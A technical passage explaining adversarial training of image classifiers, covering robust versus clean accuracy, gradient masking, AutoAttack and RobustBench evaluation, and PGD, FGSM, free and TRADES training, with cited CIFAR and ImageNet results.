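# Adversarial training of image classifiers, its cost in accuracy and its training failures

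## Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial training fits an image classifier so that it still recognises an object after someone has slightly altered the image to make the classifier fail. It has held up under close testing, while many other defences have failed, and the most robust classifiers that Croce and Hein found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) used variations of it. However, the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and the training can fail in ways that ordinary training does not. Discussing either problem requires exact terms for what an attack may do to an image and for how researchers count its successes.

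### Classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows as $p_y$ shrinks.

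In standard training, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change, found in this way, could make a network misclassify an image. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed these errors to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If every input value in a linear score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ moves by $\varepsilon$,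 up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each value changes only slightly, but the total grows with the number of values, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

An adversarial example for an image $x$ of class $y$ is an altered image $x + \delta$ that the classifier does not assign to $y$, where $\delta$ comes from a stated set of permitted changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers typically choose this set so that every altered image still truly belongs to class $y$. Otherwise, a changed prediction might be correct. In the standard setting, the attacker also has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights (a "white-box" attack).

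### How large a change is permitted

The most common limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value, and requires $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius. Image files store each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so radii appear as fractions of 255. At a radius of 8/255, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and at 4/255 anything from 96 to 104. Values must also stay on the scale, so a value of 3 can drop only to 0. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attack may use it in full on all of them at once.

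Two other norms are occasionally used: the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Both limit the overall size of the change, which the attack can spread over many values or concentrate in a few. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a usual choice for 32 × 32 images, an attack could shift every value by about 2 levels out of 255, or shift a single value by 127.

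Training a model to resist attacks under one norm only partly protects it against attacks under another. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255. In their most basic set-up, it correctly classified 37.1% of test images under those attacks, 28.9% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, and 8.8% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 75. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without the norm and the radius. Below, the norm is ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

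### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the direction of the error

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that it gets right under every permitted change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{prediction}(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be much lower. Croce and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier from standard training with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

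Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. These include every truly robust image plus an unknown number that a better attack would break, so the measured figure is an upper bound. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues find that it is often well below the true figure, especially for models whose training did not include the certification. From here on, "robust accuracy" means the measured figure, under a named attack at a named radius.

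Published upper bounds on robust accuracy have sometimes been far above the true value. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers with one fixed set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, and the original test had used an attack that needed far more computation.

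### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. The most common, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps and, after each one, moves the image back into the permitted set if it has left it. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails even when a small change to the image would cause a misclassification. Researchers call this gradient masking.

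In a toy example, an "image" is a single value $x$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels it "cat" below 0.52 and "dog" above. For a cat image with $x = 0.50$, an attack with a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, can raise $x$ to 0.531. This is above the threshold, so an adversarial example exists. If the cat logit is $k(0.52 - x)$ and the dog logit is 0, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-k(0.52-x)})$.

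With $k = 50$, the slope of the loss at the image is about 13, and one step uphill crosses the boundary. Raising $k$ to $10{,}000$ doesn't move the boundary, so the classifier gives the same answer as before for every $x$. But the slope now contains the factor $e^{-200}$, roughly $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit numbers. The attack then has no slope to follow, and the image counts as robust. Random guessing would soon expose the problem if the input were a single value, but it would usually miss it in an input with thousands of values.

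Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss had almost no effect. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of robust accuracy. Masking can also occur when the loss surface is so jagged that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a few levels away.

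### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack with such failures in mind. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, and then resumes from the best point so far. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})$, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick in the toy example has no effect on it. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which pushes the image towards each of nine chosen wrong classes in turn.
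3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class, where the first two parts look for the worst image within the radius.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and sees only the classifier's output scores, with a budget of 5,000 queries per image.

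An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The results below, all from Croce and Hein, show why they wanted such different attacks. They cover the Atzmon model, an adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues (2018), and defences by Chan and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, at a radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

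| Model | No attack | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

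On the Madry model, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, which suggests that the gradients are informative. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly, and a researcher who ran only that attack would have concluded that the defense worked. In the last row, accuracy under the combined attacks is also about two points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks fool the model on different images.

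AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The Xiao model, whose original paper had claimed 52.4%, fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and then to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had beaten the gradient-based attacks on this model, and that was a warning sign. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy measured by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and lists the same four parts.

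### RobustBench and the usual datasets

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models from many papers, evaluated with AutoAttack. For each model, it lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, any lower robust accuracy found with another attack, the architecture, the publication venue and whether training used extra data. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components and classifiers that solve an optimization problem for each input image, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness.

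Research on adversarial training mostly uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two CIFAR sets hold 32 × 32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes. The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, which are usually fed to networks at 224 × 224 pixels. The usual radius is 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet at these radii, plus 20 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

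These radii are conventions. Croce and colleagues took them from earlier literature, reasoning that changes of this size should leave the true class intact, but the same reasoning would also allow values other than 8/255. There is some reason to use a smaller radius for larger images because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a fixed ℓ∞ radius makes for a stronger attack at higher resolution. The main benefit of a shared radius is that it makes results comparable, but only within a dataset, so 50% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 can't be compared directly with 50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

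RobustBench also tests ImageNet models on fewer images, using a fixed random sample of 5,000 because attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too much compute. For a model near 50% accuracy, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. The randomness within AutoAttack adds much less error. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test on an ImageNet model with four random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.01 points.

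### Robustness to noise, blur and style is something else

"Robustness" has a second common meaning in image classification: accuracy on images with noise, blur or fog, or on drawings and other unusual renderings. This accuracy is an average over conditions fixed in advance, and the changes are often easy to see. An adversarial example instead comes from searching for the change to an image, within a small limit, that is worst for the classifier.

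In the linear score from earlier, if the weights are all of similar size and each of $d$ values moves by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, most of the movements cancel. The typical shift is then smaller than the adversarial one by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR image and nearly 390 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise at a radius where an attack easily fools it. However, Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, particularly those trained under ℓ2, tend to do better on corrupted images.

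The distinction matters for ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks that borrows many design choices from vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and reported "promising robustness behaviors" on corrupted images (ImageNet-C and a variant of it), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and a set of difficult images (ImageNet-A). ConvNeXt-T does improve on the older ResNet-50, with a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C of 53.2 against 76.7, where lower is better. But none of these tests involves an attack at a stated radius. ImageNet-A is the easiest to misread, because the paper that introduced it is titled *Natural adversarial examples*, but its images are photographs that no attack has altered. The largest ConvNeXt scores 69.3% on it, and we can't infer from that score how the same network would do under AutoAttack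 at 4/255.

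## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Standard training looks for weights that give a low loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

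$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

If training drove this quantity close to zero, permitted changes could fool the network on only a few images, whatever method the attacker used. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network, so training uses a short search instead. Most of the methods below differ in how thorough that search is, and therefore in how much computation it takes.

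### One training batch

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each. In units of 1/255, one batch of training goes like this:

1. Random start: draw a perturbation $\delta$ with every entry between −8 and 8, and add it to the image.
2. Gradient: run the altered image forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The weights don't change.
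3. Sign step: add 2 to each entry of $\delta$ where the gradient is positive and subtract 2 where it is negative.
4. Projection: reset any entry of $\delta$ above 8 to 8, and any entry below −8 to −8.
5. Clipping: reset any pixel value of $x+\delta$ above 255 to 255, and any value below 0 to 0.
6. Go back to the gradient computation until the attack has taken seven steps.
7. Weight update: run the final altered images forward and backward once more, this time to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and let the optimizer change the weights.

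The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, as with the linear score in the previous section, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full amount in its uphill direction. Using the sign also keeps the step length independent of the gradient's size, which can vary enormously between images.

Take an image with only three values, a random start of (3, −5, 0), and gradient signs that stay at (+, +, −) throughout:

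| Step | After the sign step | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (3, −5, 0) |
| 1 | (5, −3, −2) | (5, −3, −2) |
| 2 | (7, −1, −4) | (7, −1, −4) |
| 3 | (9, 1, −6) | (8, 1, −6) |
| 4 | (10, 3, −8) | (8, 3, −8) |
| 5 | (10, 5, −10) | (8, 5, −8) |
| 6 | (10, 7, −10) | (8, 7, −8) |
| 7 | (10, 9, −10) | (8, 8, −8) |

The second value starts on the opposite side of zero from the limit and needs all seven steps to reach it. If it had started at −7, it would have reached only 7. Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, but the permitted range is 16 wide. With a uniform random start, about one value in eight therefore falls short of the edge even when its gradient never changes sign. In a real network the signs do change between steps, and some values end up well inside the range.

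The table assumes pixel values far enough from 0 and 255 that clipping has no effect. If the image's values were 100, 250 and 3, the attack would finish at 108, 255 and 0, and the actual perturbation would be (8, 5, −3). Clipping always moves a value back towards the original, so it can't push the image out of the permitted set.

After the weight update, training discards the perturbation. The next time the same image appears, the attack starts from a new random point and against different weights. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

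### Why the weight update can treat the perturbation as fixed

The worst perturbation for an image depends on the weights. When the optimizer changes the weights, the worst perturbation may change too, so one might expect the weight gradient to account for this by differentiating through all seven attack steps. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows when this is unnecessary. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one image and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$. If $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ with a continuous gradient, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

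$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The example above suggests why. Suppose the maximum is at the corner (8, 8, −8) because the loss is still rising as each of the three values reaches its limit. A tiny change in the weights won't reverse any of those slopes, so the corner remains the maximum and $\phi$ changes exactly as the loss at that corner does. If the maximum is inside the permitted set, a tiny change in the weights shifts it slightly, but the loss is flat there, so the shift has no first-order effect on $\phi$.

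Real networks don't quite meet the conditions. Mądry and colleagues point out that common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, put kinks in the loss, but they argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. They also acknowledge that PGD finds local maxima, not global ones.

The appendix to the same paper claims that a step against the weight gradient at any maximizing perturbation lowers $\phi$, but this can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. The proof only shows that $\phi$ rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction when there is a tie. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −1). A small step in the direction (−1, −2), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises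 the second at a rate of 1, so the maximum rises. A small step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties may not be. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many separate maxima, far apart but with very similar losses. One run of the attack therefore does about as well as any other. The weight update uses only one of those maxima at a time, which may be a weakness, but in their experiments, at least, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

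### When the attack misses the maximum

Any perturbation the attack finds gives a loss no higher than the true maximum, so training reduces only a lower bound on that maximum. Mądry and colleagues defend this approach by noting that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. But progress outside it is not guaranteed, and the optimizer can also reduce the loss by making high-loss perturbations harder for the attack to find.

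Mądry and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack, at radius 8/255. The network's accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images, but 0.0% under seven-step PGD. They explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit.

The same architecture trained on seven-step PGD had 87.3% clean accuracy, 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% shows that the training attack missed some adversarial examples, but the robustness was mostly real. When a model by the same group was later tested with AutoAttack, its accuracy was 44.04%, less than two points below the 20-step figure.

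### FGSM, PGD, APGD and "free" training

Forward and backward passes through the network take almost all the computing time, so the number of forward-backward pairs is a convenient measure of it. Standard training needs one pair per weight update.

FGSM takes one step of the full radius:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Training with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward and backward pass for the attack and another for the weight update, so an epoch, meaning one pass over the training images, takes about as much computation as two standard epochs. The single step finds the exact maximum loss for a linear score. It is a cruder approximation for a deep network, though Mądry and colleagues note that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same point as PGD. In *Fast Is Better Than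 Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a useful classifier with FGSM at a radius of 8/255 by adding a random start. Its robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 44.01%, compared with 0.00% when the training attack started from the unaltered image. One-step training is still prone to a sudden loss of robustness known as catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for comparing how other methods handle this problem.

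Each weight update in $K$-step PGD training needs $K+1$ pairs of forward and backward passes, $K$ for the attack and one for the update itself. Wong and colleagues describe PGD training as $K$ times slower than standard training, which leaves out the pair for the weight update. Measured slowdowns are somewhat below $K+1$. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) list 780 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for seven-step PGD, a factor of about 7 where the number of passes predicts 8.

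APGD is the version of PGD with an automatic step size that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack. Its first step has length $2\varepsilon$, enough to carry any value to the edge of its range from anywhere inside it. Each later step also keeps some momentum from the previous one. With $P$ for the projection, $\eta$ for the current step size and $x_k$ for the image after $k$ steps, the update under the ℓ∞ norm is

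$$z = P\left(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right), \qquad x_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

For instance, with a radius of 8, the first step might move the perturbation from 0 to 8. If the gradient then changes sign, the plain step would move it to −8, while the step with momentum moves it to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.

The attack checks whether to halve its step size after 22%, 41% and 57% of the planned steps, and then at shrinking intervals. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the highest loss found so far has not increased since the previous checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. It returns the image with the highest loss, which may not be the last one.

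APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step, so it takes about as much compute as PGD with the same number of steps. When Croce and Hein attacked 43 models using the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most successful of six fixed PGD settings. The gain over a well-chosen step size is therefore small. With the two or three steps common in training, most of the step-size schedule never takes effect, which leaves mainly the long first step, the momentum and the choice of the best image.

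"Free" adversarial training removes the extra passes altogether. Shafahi and colleagues exploit the fact that a single backward pass can deliver the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch (zero at the very beginning).
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and collect both gradients.
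3. Update the weights with one gradient. With the other, move the perturbation by $\varepsilon$ along the sign and clip it to the permitted range.
4. Repeat the passes and both updates until the same batch has had $m$ turns, then go on to the next batch.

The usual number of epochs is divided by $m$ to keep the total computation the same. The drawbacks are that the network returns to each image fewer times and that each perturbation comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update. On CIFAR-10, training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes and gave 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and gave 87.25% and 45.84%. Reducing the repeats to $m = 2$ raised clean accuracy to 91.45% but lowered robust accuracy to 33.92%.

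Surprisingly, a perturbation made for one batch can help with the next. *SORA* connects this reuse with universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. Wong and colleagues suspected that the old perturbation was not a particularly good starting point and that any non-zero start would work. Their test supports this, as FGSM training reached 42.37% robust accuracy when it started from the previous batch's perturbation and 44.01% with a random start.

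| Training method | Attack step | Passes per weight update (forward and backward pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 1 |
| FGSM | $\varepsilon$, once | 2 |
| PGD, $K$ steps | fixed, such as $\varepsilon/4$ | $K+1$ |
| APGD, $K$ steps | $2\varepsilon$ at first, then automatic | $K+1$ |
| Free, $m$ repeats | $\varepsilon$, once per weight update | 1 |

These counts are for a single weight update, and the number of updates can matter just as much. Wong and colleagues borrowed techniques from a competition to speed up standard training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and learning rates that rise and then fall over a short run. Using these techniques, seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 69 minutes, compared with nearly 5,000 minutes for the original version by Mądry and colleagues. The faster run had higher robust accuracy (50.69% compared with 45.80%) but lower clean accuracy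 (82.46% compared with 87.30%). The two runs used different architectures, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in time is far larger than the number of attack steps could explain.

### Settings that papers often leave out

Papers that report "PGD training at 8/255" may differ in an often unreported setting, whether the network is in training mode or evaluation mode during the attack. The choice matters for batch normalization, a common layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and variance. In training mode, the layer computes these from the current batch and also updates a running average, which it uses instead in evaluation mode. An attack in training mode therefore makes the gradient for one image depend on the other images in the batch, and unless the code prevents it, every attack step updates the running average with unfinished adversarial examples.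 An attack in evaluation mode avoids both effects, but it targets a slightly different function from the one used for the weight update.

Layers that randomly switch off parts of the network raise a similar problem, because in training mode the network under attack changes from one attack step to the next. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization, which treats each image separately and works the same way in training and evaluation modes. ConvNeXt normally also skips whole blocks at random during training (stochastic depth), but Singh and colleagues left this out of their adversarial training, so the choice of mode should make little difference in their runs.

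The step size also needs to be stated, because it can greatly affect robust accuracy. In one-step training at radius 8/255, Wong and colleagues measured 44.01% robust accuracy with a step of 8/255, 46.06% with 10/255, and 0.00% with 16/255. The number of steps is not very informative by itself, because ten very small steps may cover less distance than two large ones. It is useful to check whether the number of steps times the step size reaches $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range.

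Checkpoint selection, the choice of which saved version of the network to report, can change the result without any change to the training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under FGSM. Singh and colleagues used one-step APGD on 4,000 images separate from the test set. They switched to ten steps for their larger models because several checkpoints scored almost the same under the one-step attack. Selecting with a weak attack takes less compute, but it can result in choosing a checkpoint that resists only weak attacks. If the selection images are also the test images, the reported score is too high.

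### TRADES

PGD training uses a single loss, on the altered image, and a high loss there can have two causes. The network may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify it correctly but with the decision boundary too close. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

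The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy, and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is one minus true robust accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation radius of the decision boundary, so it equals clean accuracy minus true robust accuracy. The wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its natural error is therefore 12.7% and its measured boundary error is 41.5%, so most of its failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly without the attack.

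Neither error has a useful gradient, because an image counts as either right or wrong with nothing in between. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each with a smoother quantity that a network can learn from. With two classes, a network can output a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction. A permitted image $x'$ crosses the boundary when $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. Now take a function $\phi$ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or less, such as $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$. The average of

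$$\max_{x'} \phi\left(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\right)$$

can't be smaller than the boundary error, whatever positive value $\lambda$ has, because dividing by $\lambda$ doesn't change the sign. A similar argument bounds the natural error in terms of the ordinary training loss. Lowering the two terms together thus lowers an upper bound on the robust error. Zhang and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions on $\phi$, no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution and every classifier.

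The method that follows from this is called TRADES. For more than two classes, its loss in the form now common is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{CE}\left(p_\theta(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two such lists are and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\beta$ equals $1/\lambda$ in the original notation.

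Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a general classification loss, such as cross-entropy, instead of KL. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a KL version. The same $\delta$ maximizes both cross-entropy and KL (in the order written here), because they differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues call the extension to many classes a heuristic, so the guarantee for two classes doesn't automatically carry over.

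Unlike the attack in PGD training, the attack in TRADES doesn't use the label. It looks for the permitted image on which the network's prediction differs most from its prediction on the original. It can't start from the original, because the two predictions are identical there, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. TRADES therefore starts by adding a tiny amount of random noise, about a quarter of one pixel level, and then takes ordinary PGD steps. The weight update has to run both the original and the altered image through the network, so TRADES needs roughly one more forward and backward pass than PGD training with the same number of steps.

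With $\beta = 0$ the loss reduces to standard training. As $\beta$ grows, the loss gives more weight to stable predictions relative to correct ones, and in the extreme a network could satisfy the second term by giving the same answer for every image. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD, and the boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

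| Network | β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 39.50 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 28.31 |

For ResNet-18, the tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as $\beta$ rises. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6.0 points and loses 5.3. The larger network still gains 7.5 points of robust accuracy and loses only 3.7 points of clean accuracy when $\beta$ rises from 1 to 6. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points. The clean accuracy lost at a given $\beta$ thus depends on the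 data and the network.

Zhang and colleagues report that the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack. TRADES with $\beta = 1$ scored higher on both measures, though the two training set-ups differed in more than the loss. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ only from 56.61% to 56.43%. But running more steps of the same attack is a weak check for gradient masking, and TRADES runs can produce inflated robust accuracy, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines.

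### What extra attack steps buy

On CIFAR at the usual radius of 8/255, training with more PGD steps clearly improves robust accuracy. Using the same fast training techniques for both methods, Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their best one-step method and 50.69% with seven-step PGD, while clean accuracy fell from 83.81% to 82.46%. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues found that going from two steps to seven raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 17.08% to 22.76%, but lowered clean accuracy from 67.94% to 59.87% and made training take two and a half times as long.

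On ImageNet, where the radius is usually 4/255, the gain is much smaller. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T for 50 epochs with APGD, replacing the usual first layer with a convolutional stem (a pair of overlapping convolutions). All their figures here were measured under AutoAttack.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 50 | 1 | 71.0 | 46.4 |
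| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 69.1 | 47.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 300 | 2 | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 300 | 3 | 72.70 | 50.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250 | 2 | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250 | 3 | 75.18 | 56.28 |

The second step adds 1.1 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The third adds 0.7 points for the small network and 0.14 for ConvNeXt-B, which has about three times as many parameters. The 0.14-point difference is seven of the 5,000 test images, too few to be evidence of a gain.

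Singh and colleagues ran the one-step version to test whether their advantage over earlier work came only from a stronger training attack. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, trained with one step for 110 epochs, has 44.40% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' one-step model beats it by 2.0 points and their two-step model by 3.1, so most of the advantage must come from other parts of the recipe.

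The comparison between one and two steps uses the same number of epochs for both, so the two-step run uses more compute. Two-step training needs three pairs of passes per update and one-step training needs two, and Singh and colleagues equate 50 two-step epochs with 75 one-step epochs. The 1.1-point difference might therefore shrink if the one-step run got the extra 25 epochs. Training the two-step model for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised its robust accuracy by about 2 points and its clean accuracy by 3.6, but took six times the compute.

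The smaller radius probably explains part of the contrast with CIFAR, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance and a single step gets closer to the true maximum. Singh and colleagues chose two steps as a good compromise between robustness and training time.

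## Sudden loss of robustness under one-step training attacks

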